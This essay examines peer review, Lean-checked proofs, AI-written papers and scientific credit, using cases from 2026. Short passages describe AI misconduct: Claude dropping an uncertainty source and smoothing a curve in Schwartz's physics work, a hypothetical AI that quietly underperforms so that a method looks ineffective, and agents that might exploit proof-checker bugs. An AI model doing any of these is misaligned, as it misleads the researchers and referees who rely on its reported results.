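Mathematicians came to accept Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture even though it never appeared in a journal. Several teams spent years checking the arguments in his preprints and writing long accounts that supplied details he had left out, and their work convinced the field.

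In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki posted four papers claiming to prove the abc conjecture, a problem about the prime factors of three numbers related by a + b = c. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported a gap that they thought no small change could repair, and Mochizuki rejected their reading. A journal that belongs to Mochizuki's institute published the papers in 2021. He is its chief editor, but a special committee that excluded him made the decision. The proof has passed peer review, but the field as a whole hasn't accepted it.

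In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. The proof consisted of some 250 pages and three gigabytes of computation. After years of work, the referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* said they were "99% certain" but unable to check all the computations, and the journal published the main paper in 2005 with that caveat. Hales had already begun a project to write out the whole proof in a form that a computer could check. The project finished in 2014, and Hales (2026) estimates in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that it took about 20 work-years.

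Fukui sees authority in these cases moving from the journal to the community and then to the machine. There are only a few cases, and as he says, nobody has put Mochizuki's argument through the same test as the others. But they show that "has it been refereed?" can be the wrong question to ask about a proof.

### How the Riemann hypothesis was certified

The Riemann zeta function, written ζ(s), takes a complex number s and returns another. It equals zero at the negative even numbers and at infinitely many other points. The Riemann hypothesis is that all these other points have real part ½. If they do, the prime numbers are distributed about as evenly as anyone could expect.

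On 20 November 2026 Alpöge posted his four-page note with an archive of 175,187 Lean files. The note describes how he and Claude arrived at the argument, but the proof is only in the files. Alpöge said he could easily have generated a long document, but thought it inappropriate to post something huge and unreadable. He mentioned having reached more than 250,000 pages. Imperatrice (2026) reports in *« C’était une blague »* that this figure spread worldwide before he said it was a joke. He also admitted that his Lean code was full of rubbish.

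Untidy code doesn't affect whether the proof is valid. Lean's kernel checks that each step of a finished proof follows, by fixed logical rules, from axioms, definitions or theorems it has already checked, so a pointless detour does no harm if its steps are sound. The kernel differs most from the referees Greiffenhagen studied in that its check doesn't depend on an opinion of the author and covers every step, even those that look routine.

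Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out four questions to ask about any proof that comes with Lean code, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The organisations behind Lean and its library, Mathlib, answered them one by one in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026):

- Does the formal statement mean what the theorem means? Alpöge had proved the version of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
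- Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors? Dozens of people had compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
- Does the code prove that statement and not some other one? Volunteers wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.
- Is the proof valid? Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

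Some of those people kept public logs. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, editor-in-chief of a number theory journal, ran his checks on the day of the release. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that all the files had compiled by 16:43 Universal Time and that Lean's kernel had rechecked every one by about 18:17. An independent checker called nanoda accepted the whole proof at 19:05, after 28 minutes. Sutherland also lists two older programs that returned no result because they could not handle one construction in the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a separate set of checks at the University of Waterloo finished without an error on 21 November.

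Both men also listed the axioms on which the theorem depends and found only Lean's three standard ones. The list matters because a kernel will accept any statement that an author assumes as an axiom.

The joint statement came out on 21 November. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, and by the next day six kernels had accepted that as well. Mathematicians were still working out why the proof works. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for the Riemann hypothesis, requires publication in a suitable outlet, a two-year wait and general acceptance. As Fukui observes, these rules date from a time when nobody could check such a proof directly.

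In principle anyone can repeat the checks, though not on an ordinary laptop. Sutherland advises having about 100 gigabytes of memory. Earlier in the autumn, Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His own machine ran out of memory, and he declined to make any claims about the proof until he could see it compile. Anthropic lent him a computer with 96 processor cores.

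Trust in a proof without a formal version still depends on the standing of whoever vouches for it. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, announced on his blog a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo. The number theorist Persiflage (2026), in the post *Initial Thoughts on RH*, objects that the announcement gave the work the president's implicit endorsement, though he had no objection to Masullo posting the proof himself.

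### What a kernel leaves to people

A kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it because the kernel failed to check one part of a definition, and an outdated copy of nanoda accepted it because of an unrelated bug. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, says in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that his team had a fix ready an hour after receiving a short proof of the contradiction.

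Some people worried that AI systems would look for such bugs instead of doing the proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says he has seen AI agents try this only when asked. But he thought Lean needed a checker that had itself been proved reliable, and he supervised Claude in writing one, called con-leche. The proof shows that con-leche can't accept a contradiction, provided that set theory is consistent. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, warns that the software used to build con-leche could still contain bugs, so Breitner also had AI translate con-leche into another programming language. A false proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have had to exploit different faults in several programs, which is far less likely than one referee missing a step.

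It is harder to check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but nobody can prove it, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and setting a, b and c to 0 refutes the claim. A mistake that makes a theorem trivially true is more dangerous. If a theorem begins with a condition that nothing can satisfy, the kernel will correctly accept a proof of it, even though the theorem is worthless.

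Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short enough to read. For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not a negative even number and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is ½. The condition s ≠ 1 excludes a point where the zeta function has no value. Functions in Lean must have a value everywhere, so the library assigns ζ(1) one that nobody deliberately chose. Fukui recounts that Buzzard and another mathematician noticed a problem with an early version that lacked this condition. If the assigned value had been 0, then 1 would have counted as a zero with the wrong real part, and the formal hypothesis would have been false. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll showed that the value is about −0.98. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025), their journal article, presents a formal statement of the hypothesis, and it appeared more than a year before anyone had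 a proof.

Fukui concludes that these people were the real referees of Alpöge's theorem. He argues that the main work of review now happens before the proof, when someone decides what the formal statement should be. This is persuasive for a famous problem that many people have examined. Sutherland also connected the theorem to two inequalities about ordinary whole numbers that don't involve zeros. This gives the formal statement some further support, since a faulty definition of the zeta function would probably have prevented the connection.

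Most theorems get much less attention. In November 2026 an AI-generated library contained a formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement's meaning depended on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the ones for the exceptional groups on the list. OpenAI released about 290 results with Lean code in October 2026. For about 38 of them, the code stated something other than the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that the two matched.

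Formal checking has become much easier. Claude produced the 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Mitchell Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to check their own papers. If this becomes routine, a journal could require a formal proof at submission and have its referees spend their eight to ten hours on whether the statement is right and whether it matters.

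### The magic square

Fukui's own paper shows what happens when the proof is wrong. In 2026 Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, submitted a long paper to a number theory journal on a well-known open problem about magic squares, in which every row, column and diagonal has the same sum. He claimed to prove that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers.

The reviewer didn't look for an error. The reviewer explained that claimed proofs of this problem almost always contain a subtle mistake, and that few number theorists would agree to search a long paper for it. The reviewer advised formalising the argument in Lean, with the help of AI coding agents, and publishing the formal proof before submitting the paper anywhere.

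Fukui had never written any Lean, but he spent the next few months formalizing his argument in it. The argument went step by step through the number of different primes dividing the entries of the square, counting only primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Lean accepted the cases with up to two such primes, but not the general step that was supposed to cover the rest. The manuscript had relied on the fact that certain polynomials are not squares, when it needed the stronger claim that their values are never square numbers. For example, t² + 1 isn't the square of any polynomial, but at t = 0 its value is 1, which is a square number.

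Lean verified that the theorem follows if the missing claim is true, but it did not point out the mistake as a referee might. To get that verification, Fukui had to write the claim down as a separate assumption, and he could then see that his sixty pages contained no proof of it. Anyone who wants to continue the work can start from that claim.

The reviewer's forecast was right, and it took far less time than a full reading. Such forecasts are a reasonable way to decide what to read in full, but this one would have been the same if Fukui's proof had been one of the rare correct ones, whereas the kernel's result depends only on the proof. Fukui thinks affiliation may still matter, because people still decide whose files to check. He doesn't know whether dozens of volunteers would have lent their computers overnight to an unknown author.

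### Results that no kernel can check

Fukui limits his argument to claims that people can state formally, which excludes most of science. Rerunning an analysis cannot show whether the measurements were accurate. One of Greiffenhagen's editors said that referees in other fields "don't go into someone's lab and verify all of their techniques".

Referees also miss many weaknesses that are visible in the paper itself. In 1998 Fiona Godlee and two colleagues inserted eight weaknesses into a paper that the *British Medical Journal* was about to publish and sent it to 420 referees. The 221 who reviewed it commented on an average of two of the eight, and 16% mentioned none.

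So it is unsurprising that a paper by an AI system can pass peer review. The AI Scientist, built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its university collaborators, carries out computational research projects. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026), it automated the whole process, which included generating the idea, running the code, analysing the results, writing the manuscript and simulating a peer review. In 2025, with the organisers' agreement, the team submitted three papers by a later version of the system to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The human referees knew that some of the 43 submissions might come from an AI system, but not which ones.

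One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's usual acceptance threshold and higher than the scores of about 55% of the human-written papers. The other two did not meet the threshold. The team withdrew the successful paper before publication, as it had planned from the start.

Sakana AI judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference, which accepts 20 to 30% of submissions, compared with 60 to 70% for workshops of this kind. People had picked the three from a larger number that the system produced. The team also found citation errors, such as crediting a 2016 work with a type of neural network that two other researchers had introduced in 1997. When *Nature* published an account of the system in 2026, the authors still listed underdeveloped ideas, weak methods and inaccurate citations among the system's failings.

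One acceptance out of three hand-picked papers is weak evidence about the system, and AI models have improved a lot since early 2025. The acceptance is better evidence about the review, because three referees were satisfied with a paper that its own makers thought had serious shortcomings. Given the results from NeurIPS, another three might have rejected it. Accepting it was not clearly a mistake, though, since the standard for a workshop is whether a paper is worth discussing.

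The accepted paper reported a negative result. The system had tried a method for training neural networks to combine familiar elements in new ways, and the method had not helped. Readers of such a paper have to trust that whoever tried the method did so properly. Referees generally assume that human authors did, because people who want a discovery are motivated to make their idea work.

The same assumption may not be justified for an AI system. Suppose a system did worse work on certain tasks than it could, without reporting this, and someone wrote up the results as evidence that a method doesn't work. The code would run, the numbers would be genuine, and a referee who reran the analysis would get the same figures.

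Whoever ran the system could look for the problem by giving it comparable tasks under different descriptions and checking whether the quality of the work changed. A referee who has only the manuscript can't make that comparison.

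## What does publication show about the author?

A philosophy department that advertises a permanent post may receive several hundred applications. Nobody on the hiring committee has time to read everything the applicants have written, so the committee looks at where each of them has published. Tenure committees and funding agencies do much the same, and in most fields a researcher with few publications has little chance of being hired, tenured or funded. On the competence account, publication matters mainly because a paper in a selective journal is evidence that its author can do research.

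Publication was never perfect evidence about an author. In APS's *AI Revolution or Revulsion?*, a psychology journal editor points out that researchers at elite institutions hire editors and have students and postdocs who do a lot of their writing. But a committee could at least assume that somebody named on the paper had understood the work.

### Why a credential has to be costly

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained why employers might rely on a credential even if earning it teaches people nothing. In his example, employers can't observe ability directly, but pay more to people with a degree. If the higher pay is worth the time, effort and money of getting a degree for able people but not for others, only able people get one, and employers are right to treat graduates as able. If a degree is easy enough to be worth getting for everyone, everyone gets one, and employers learn nothing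 from it.

The same reasoning applies to papers. Say a permanent post is worth three years of work to an applicant, and a publishable paper takes an able applicant one year and a less able applicant five. Only the able applicant will write one. Now suppose AI makes both of them twelve times faster, so a paper takes them one month and five months. Both will write one, but the department can separate them again by asking for twelve papers, which take one year and five years. The referees then have twelve times as much to read. If AI instead lets both applicants write a paper in a month, no number of papers will tell them apart. Publication can therefore still show ability when AI saves everyone a lot of work, as long as writing papers remains much easier for able people than for others.

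Some able people never publish and some less able people do, so a publication makes it more likely, but not certain, that its author is able. Imagine 1,000 applicants, of whom 200 are able. If 60% of the able applicants and 10% of the others publish, that makes 120 able authors and 80 others. A publication then raises the chance that an applicant is able from 20% to 60%. If AI lets half of the other 800 publish, and the number of able authors stays at 120, the chance falls to about 23%, barely above the 20% for an applicant chosen at random.

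| | Able authors | Other authors | Chance that an author is able |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| AI helps only the less able | 120 | 400 | 23% |
| AI also lets every able applicant publish | 200 | 400 | 33% |

AI would probably help able applicants publish too, but that wouldn't make publication a reliable sign of ability again. Even if all of them published, they would be only a third of the 600 applicants with publications. A committee could then safely reject anyone without a publication, but it would still have to choose among those 600.

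### Polished prose as a sign of quality

These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. But in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured what happened to a related signal, the quality of the writing. They studied 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (life sciences) and SSRN (social sciences and law).

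To find out which authors were using AI, the team had a language model rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared how often particular words appeared in the originals and the rewrites. They then looked for the same differences in later abstracts. They counted an author as an AI user from the first manuscript their detector flagged, and compared the author's output before and after with that of similar authors who had not started using AI.

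After authors started using AI, they posted 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions gained the most, between 43% and 89% depending on the server, compared with 24% to 46% for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. So a long list of publications used to be partly evidence that its author wrote English easily. To the extent that AI removes this advantage, the list becomes better evidence of research ability.

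The team also scored each text's complexity from the length of its sentences and words, and checked which of the preprints posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Manuscripts with more complex writing were more likely to have been published if they showed no signs of AI use, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. The same reversal appeared in referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to the 2024 ICLR conference, and promotional language showed a similar pattern.

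Kusumegi and colleagues think complex prose used to be a rough sign that an author was careful and knew the subject well, but no longer was once it became easy to produce. That is plausible, but they do not claim to have shown cause and effect. Their detector misses authors who edit AI text heavily, so careless authors are probably overrepresented among the flagged manuscripts, and their research may have been careless too. The AI models in use at the time were also much weaker than current ones.

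The results also don't show that publication had become a worse credential. If anything, they are mildly encouraging, because referees in 2023 and 2024 were turning down the most elaborate AI-assisted manuscripts and don't seem to have been fooled by the prose. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that once busy editors and referees can't use the writing as a shortcut, they may rely more on an author's reputation and university. Researchers without a famous affiliation, whom AI had helped to write more, would then find it harder to get their work considered. A hiring committee with 520 published applicants would be tempted to do the same.

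### The article that Claude wrote

In August 2026 *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, a leading journal of moral and political philosophy, gave the competence account as its reason for banning AI-authored work. It had just published an article written mostly by Claude.

Simon Goldstein, an associate professor at the University of Hong Kong, submitted the article. On 13 August the philosophy news site Daily Nous published his account of how he made it. Goldstein supplied the thesis, focused the topic, developed some of the arguments, corrected errors, edited some of the prose and approved each draft, and Claude did the rest. He compared himself to a "heavy-handed supervisor" writing with a doctoral student, as happens in some fields. The journal knew all this when it accepted the article. It listed Goldstein as the only author and mentioned Claude in the acknowledgements, which it places at the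 end.

Goldstein's reasons are close to the transmission account. Linacre (2026) quotes him in *Philosophically speaking* as saying that his goal is to discover "new, important truths" and that using AI well increases the number of them. Jason Brennan of Georgetown University, the journal's editor-in-chief, presented the publication as an experiment. He thought it reasonable to ask whether journals should require more prominent disclosure when AI does this much of the work, and said readers' comments might influence the journal's eventual policy.

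Philosophers argued about this question at length, as part of a wider dispute over using AI in their research. In *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, Kaufman (2026) says he thinks philosophy is more like literature, so it matters whose ideas they are and how that person expresses them. He rejects the idea that philosophy exists to accumulate important truths, which would mean it didn't matter how anyone arrived at them. Philosophers have disagreed about every major question for millennia, he wrote, and the same theories keep returning after supposedly being refuted.

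One reader replied that this is a selection effect, because questions become scientific when people learn how to make progress on them, as happened with the question of whether matter consists of atoms. Another reader suggested that philosophers accumulate more modest results, such as knowledge of which arguments fail and why, and that AI should be very good at finding these. Linacre, who works for the journal-indexing company Cabells, thought the volume of the response had justified publishing the article.

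By 24 August the journal had decided to prohibit AI-authored content. Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* quotes the explanation that Seth Lazar of Johns Hopkins University, one of the associate editors, posted on X. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Journals have at least two functions, which are to spread new knowledge and to identify and credential talented researchers.
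2. There are many other ways to spread new knowledge, but few other ways to credential researchers.
3. A talented researcher is, roughly, someone who can do the work alone or together with other researchers.
4. So the journal should not publish work by AI.

Lazar's argument doesn't depend on AI-written philosophy being bad. Even if Goldstein is right that Claude helps him find important truths, Lazar could reply that Goldstein should post them on a website.

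### Whether the ban protects the credential

Schuklenk, like Eva and colleagues, would leave hiring committees to work out who deserves credit for a paper. But every committee would have to repeat the same investigation for every applicant, and few have the time. A journal could investigate each paper once for everyone. That is a good reason for a journal to care about provenance (who or what produced a text, and how), but it doesn't yet justify a ban.

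A journal could instead label AI-written articles clearly. A committee that knows Claude wrote most of an article can discount it as a credential, so the article does little damage. In Goldstein's case the label was easy to miss because it was in the acknowledgements, which a CV doesn't show. A philosophy competition for AI systems handles this better. Its organisers require every entry to have a human "custodian" who supplies a real name and answers correspondence but doesn't count as the author (Weinberg, 2026, *A Request from an AI*). A journal with such a rule could publish Claude's article without giving anyone a credential for it. Lazar's one remaining argument would be that a selective journal prints few articles, so each one by an AI system takes a place that could have given a person a credential.

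Undisclosed AI use is a bigger threat to the credential, and a ban prevents it only if authors obey or editors can catch them. Goldstein was open about his use of AI, but many others probably are not. Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026) reports Maximilian Noichl's estimate that 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance, though the figure varies with the detection software and its settings. Some of that assistance may have been minor.

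In the invented example, AI allowed 320 additional people of lower ability to publish. If a ban stopped half of them, 120 of the remaining 360 authors would be able, so the chance that an author is able would recover from 23% to 33%. But the 160 who still published with AI would be those willing to break the rule, so the credential would partly reward dishonesty.

Editors may be getting better at catching AI-written papers. *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a preprint that tested whether leading AI models could tell from a single text if a person or an AI system had written it. The models could, and they could often name the person too. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, identified who wrote 56% of private peer reviews. An editor could use such a model to enforce a ban on AI writing, if it still works on text that someone has edited. But a referee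 could also use it to find out who wrote an anonymous manuscript, which would make it easier to judge the paper by the author's reputation.

Without a reliable test for AI authorship, editors who require human authors have to rely on promises and suspicion. The philosopher Eli Alshanetsky made this objection in a discussion at Daily Nous. He wrote that to get published, authors would need either to have the editors' trust already or to know how to write in a way that a particular group reads as human. Both requirements favour insiders, though a credential is most useful to people who are unknown.

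### Talks, oral examinations and supervised work

Lazar's second premise is that there are few other ways to credential researchers. The most obvious alternative is to have people explain and defend their work in person. An examiner can ask why an argument needs a certain assumption, then ask what happens without it. A candidate who relied on an AI system will eventually struggle to answer. The contest that Tartaglia won in 1535 tested ability in a similar way.

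Suppose the committee in the invented example gives every published applicant an oral examination, which 90% of the able and 10% of the others pass. Of the 120 able authors, 108 pass, and so do 40 of the 400 others. About 73% of those who pass are able, which is better than publication achieved before AI. But the committee has to hold 520 examinations. It would need to shorten the list first, perhaps by looking at publications or universities, which brings back the original problem. Oral assessment in teaching has a similar limit. Weinberg (2026), in *Mini-Heap*, links to Joe Cruz's case for courses built on live debate and oral defence, which Cruz says work only if classes are small enough.

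There is little evidence yet on how well oral examinations screen people out. One instructor, quoted in Weinberg's *Overwhelming Cheating* (2026), told the 24 students in an online course that they would have live oral examinations by video. Seven dropped the course that day, though students drop courses for many reasons. The prospect of an examination did not stop others from cheating on written work, and the instructor later reported 10 of the 13 active students for using AI to cheat. This was one undergraduate course, and the result may not apply to people who hope for a research career, because they have more to lose.

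Oral examinations also measure something slightly different from research ability. Some people who think well when they have months to work on a problem do badly in front of an audience. Oral examinations also bring back a disadvantage for researchers working in a second language, which AI has reduced by making it easier for them to write in that language.

Supervised work avoids some of this, because a supervisor who meets a student every week for years has seen the student get stuck, abandon ideas and find better ones, and knows more about the student's ability than any referee does. The dissertation alone is becoming less informative. *AI Use in STEM and Philosophy Dissertations* (Weinberg, 2026) reports a working paper by Daniel Gross, Dror Shvadron and Hansen Zhang, who examined nearly all American doctoral dissertations in science and engineering from 2019 to 2026. They found no AI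 writing before 2023, but found it in 29% of the dissertations filed in 2026. AI writing doesn't show that AI did the research, since a student may have done every experiment and asked a model only to improve the English.

Some departments are trying to protect the dissertation as a credential. The philosophy department at the University at Albany forbids students to have AI write any part of a thesis or compile its bibliography, but lets them use it for small sentence-level edits (Weinberg 2026, *Albany Philosophy's AI Policy*). The department plans to revisit the rule next year. A supervisor can enforce this rule more easily than an editor, because a supervisor can easily notice when a student can't discuss last week's chapter. But a hiring committee learns what the supervisor saw only through a letter of recommendation, and letters count most when the committee knows the writer.

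Lazar seems to expect more from meeting in person. In October 2026 he launched an annual conference and volume on the philosophy of AI. Weinberg's *New* (2026) quotes him as saying that the conference is especially important now that AI can "one-shot" a superficially plausible philosophy paper (produce it from a single request). If he is right about papers, his second premise looks weaker, because a talk to specialists followed by an hour of questions is also a way to find talented people. But a talk reaches fewer of them than a journal does, and they have to be able to attend.

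### Directing an AI system as a skill

Goldstein's critics could say that he had an AI system do his job. He could reply that directing an AI system well is now part of the job, and that not everyone could have produced a publishable article with Claude.

*Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a test of how much direction matters. The physicist Matthew Schwartz supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation in theoretical physics without touching a file himself. They went through 110 drafts and produced a paper in two weeks, when he would normally expect one to take a year. At one stage Claude seemed to have fixed every error and made an excellent plot with an uncertainty band. Schwartz found that Claude had left out one source of uncertainty because the band looked too wide, and had then adjusted the curve to make it smoother. He realised he would have to check every step.

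Schwartz could spot this because he knew how physicists normally calculate such a band. A less able person would presumably have accepted the plot. So at least with that model, directing AI took much of the ability that publication used to certify, along with some new skills. But someone who reads only the finished paper can't tell whether the human author caught ten such mistakes or the system made none, and the second becomes more likely as models improve.

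If Goldstein published his exchanges with Claude, a committee could see which arguments were his and which errors he corrected, though few committees would read 110 drafts. A long list of good papers might also show mainly that the author's university could afford a lot of computing, if Strohmaier (2026) is right to expect, in *AI for Philosophy*, that AI systems will drive a significant part of philosophical research and make the discipline capital-intensive.

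A department that wanted to hire people who direct AI well could test that skill directly. It could give every candidate the same system, computing budget and unsolved problem for a week, then question them about their results. Since the conditions would be the same, differences in the results would be better evidence of ability than a publication list. The test might need to change every few months, because skill in working around one model's faults may be useless with the next.

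### What the author shows about the paper

On the competence account, a paper is evidence of its author's competence. In July 2026 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel reasoned in the other direction, arguing that knowing an expert human wrote a text gives readers a reason to take it seriously. He concluded that philosophy journals should reject AI-written submissions.

Schwitzgebel argues, as quoted by Daily Nous, that readers have limited time and often can't judge the details of an argument outside their specialism, so they need evidence about how good the evidence in front of them is. A journal's acceptance is one example. He thinks human authorship is another, because experts think differently from language models, and better, and because their choice of words reflects distinctions they may not know they are making. He accepts that a sound argument is sound whoever produces it, but thinks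 that knowing a human expert wrote it helps readers decide whether to read it and how far to trust it before they have checked it.

A reader in the same discussion gave an example of the difference. This reader used to assume that a difficult passage by a human author made sense and was worth working through. They didn't have that confidence in a difficult passage by Claude, which made them notice how much they had been trusting authors.

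Dale Miller objected that publication in *Ethics*, another leading philosophy journal, is already such strong evidence of a paper's quality that it hardly matters whether a human wrote it. He allowed that human authorship may help someone decide whether to open an unknown paper on the internet. Another commenter answered that articles vary a lot even in the best journals, and that the author has usually thought about the topic far more than any referee. Miller agreed that he would rather read a philosopher he respects, but he wasn't sure how much he should prefer a paper by a human he knew nothing about to one by an AI system.

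Miller's objection is convincing for people who read published articles, but less so for editors. An editor must choose which submissions to send to referees before there is any acceptance to rely on, and the author's identity may be one of the few clues available. What it indicates depends on the field. Schwitzgebel's premise that experts think better than language models is disputed even in philosophy, and after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis it would be hard to defend as a general rule in mathematics.

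## Why does credit go to whoever publishes first, and does that still work when a machine makes the discovery?

Scientists care who made a discovery first even when no job depends on it. In 1856 Charles Darwin wrote that he rather hated the idea of writing for priority, but that he would certainly be vexed if anyone published his doctrines before him. The sociologist Robert Merton collected many such cases and argued in 1957 that they arise because science as an institution prizes originality and rewards it with recognition. He argued that vanity doesn't explain them, because modest people fought over priority too, and so did friends of the discoverer who had nothing to gain.

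Recognition is also nearly all that a discoverer gets to keep. A patent lets an inventor stop others from using the invention, but a mathematician who publishes a theorem can only expect others to name her when they use it. Someone who proves the same theorem a month later gives mathematicians little they didn't already have and, under the priority rule, usually gets little credit, however hard he worked.

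Warren Hagstrom, another sociologist, compared papers to gifts in 1965. Authors hand over their findings without payment, and their colleagues give them recognition in return. As with other gifts, it is bad manners to say you expect something back, which may be why scientists play down their wish for credit. Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar thought credit was more like capital, which scientists want so that they can reinvest it. In 1979, after Latour had spent nearly two years in a Californian hormone laboratory, they described a cycle in which recognition brings grants, grants pay for equipment and staff, and these produce the data for papers that bring more recognition.

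### How credit spreads researchers out

The credit account adds that competition for recognition helps science by influencing what people choose to work on. If everyone picks the most promising approach to a problem and it fails, nobody has been working on an alternative. Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that a community may want some of its members to pursue a theory that the evidence doesn't favour. Michael Strevens, in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), explains the priority rule as a device for dividing researchers among rival programmes in a way that benefits society.

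Suppose four researchers want to solve the same problem, and each can choose approach A or approach B. Approach A has a 0.50 probability of success with one researcher, 0.60 with two, 0.65 with three and 0.68 with four. Approach B has a 0.30 probability with one and 0.35 with two. Each researcher expects an equal share of any credit their approach earns, so three people on A can each expect 0.65 ÷ 3, or about 0.22, of the full credit.

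| On A | On B | Expected credit for each person on A | Expected credit for each person on B | Chance that at least one approach succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.17 | – | 0.68 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.74 |

If all four start on A, any of them can do better by moving to B, where a lone researcher's expected credit is 0.30 instead of 0.17. Once one has moved, nobody gains by switching. A second person leaving A would drop from 0.22 to 0.18, and the person on B would drop from 0.30 to 0.17 by going back. This division also gives the best chance that someone solves the problem. Both approaches fail with probability 0.35 × 0.70, or about 0.24, so at least one succeeds with probability of about 0.76. Researchers seeking only credit therefore divide themselves the same way as researchers who care only about solving the problem and know what the others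 are doing.

The example leaves out a lot. It assumes that:

- everyone knows the odds and is equally able;
- the two approaches succeed or fail independently;
- nobody wants anything except credit;
- each approach earns its own credit, although under a strict priority rule the first to succeed would take all of it.

The result also depends on the numbers chosen. If a lone researcher on B had a chance of only 0.16, nobody would leave A for it, even though one person moving would raise the overall chance of success from 0.68 to about 0.71. This is because credit depends on a person's share of a method's chance of success, which can differ from how much that person adds to the overall chance.

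Felipe Romero objects in *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) that Kitcher and Strevens assume published findings will hold up when someone repeats the work. The priority rule gives people little reason to check, since whoever repeats an experiment is by definition second. This is a serious problem in psychology or medicine, but a smaller one for a theorem that Lean's kernel has accepted. Rubin and Schneider argue in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* (2020) that credit also depends on how news spreads through a community. If two groups make a discovery at about the same time, the better-connected one may get the credit because more people hear about its work first.

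### Ten thousand researchers who want nothing

An AI system has no career, so the promise of credit can't persuade it to try approach B, but nobody has to persuade it. OpenAI's agents showed this in September 2026 when they solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water flow. The problem is whether a flow that starts smoothly can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. The agents proved that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the official statement of the problem allows. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company asked some groups of agents to prove that singularities never form and others to prove that they can, and encouraged them to try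 different approaches. After nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem in about 50 hours, the company moved agents from the other prize problems. The group that found the proof had around 10,000 agents.

In the invented example, a company with four agents would assign three to A and one to B. It could still assign one to B if B's chance of success were only 0.16, when no researcher competing for credit would choose B. So a company doesn't need credit to divide work between projects, which is the purpose Kitcher and Strevens said credit serves.

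Companies still compete to be first. OpenAI started its effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems. It says it published to report on the progress of its models, and it does not intend to claim the prize. Latour and Woolgar's cycle fits this fairly well, with investors and customers in place of funding agencies. A famous result can help a company raise money for computers, which help it get the next result. But this cycle rewards results that make headlines, and there is no reason to expect these to be the ones other researchers most need.

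### Who solved Navier–Stokes?

At least four parties have some claim to the credit. The oldest claim belongs to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, mathematicians in Spain. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, most specialists were relying on computer simulations when Martínez-Zoroa developed a method that didn't need them in his 2021 dissertation. The method combines infinitely many well-behaved flows into a cascade that has a singularity. By 2023 he and Córdoba had used it on a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, but they needed a messy outside force, and the prize problem requires a smooth one.

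Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge took up this method and worked for about a year with several AI systems, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex. By 22 August they had a proof, checked in Lean, that the Euler equations can develop a singularity under a smooth force. The rumours that prompted OpenAI to start work were about them, although they had not solved a prize problem.

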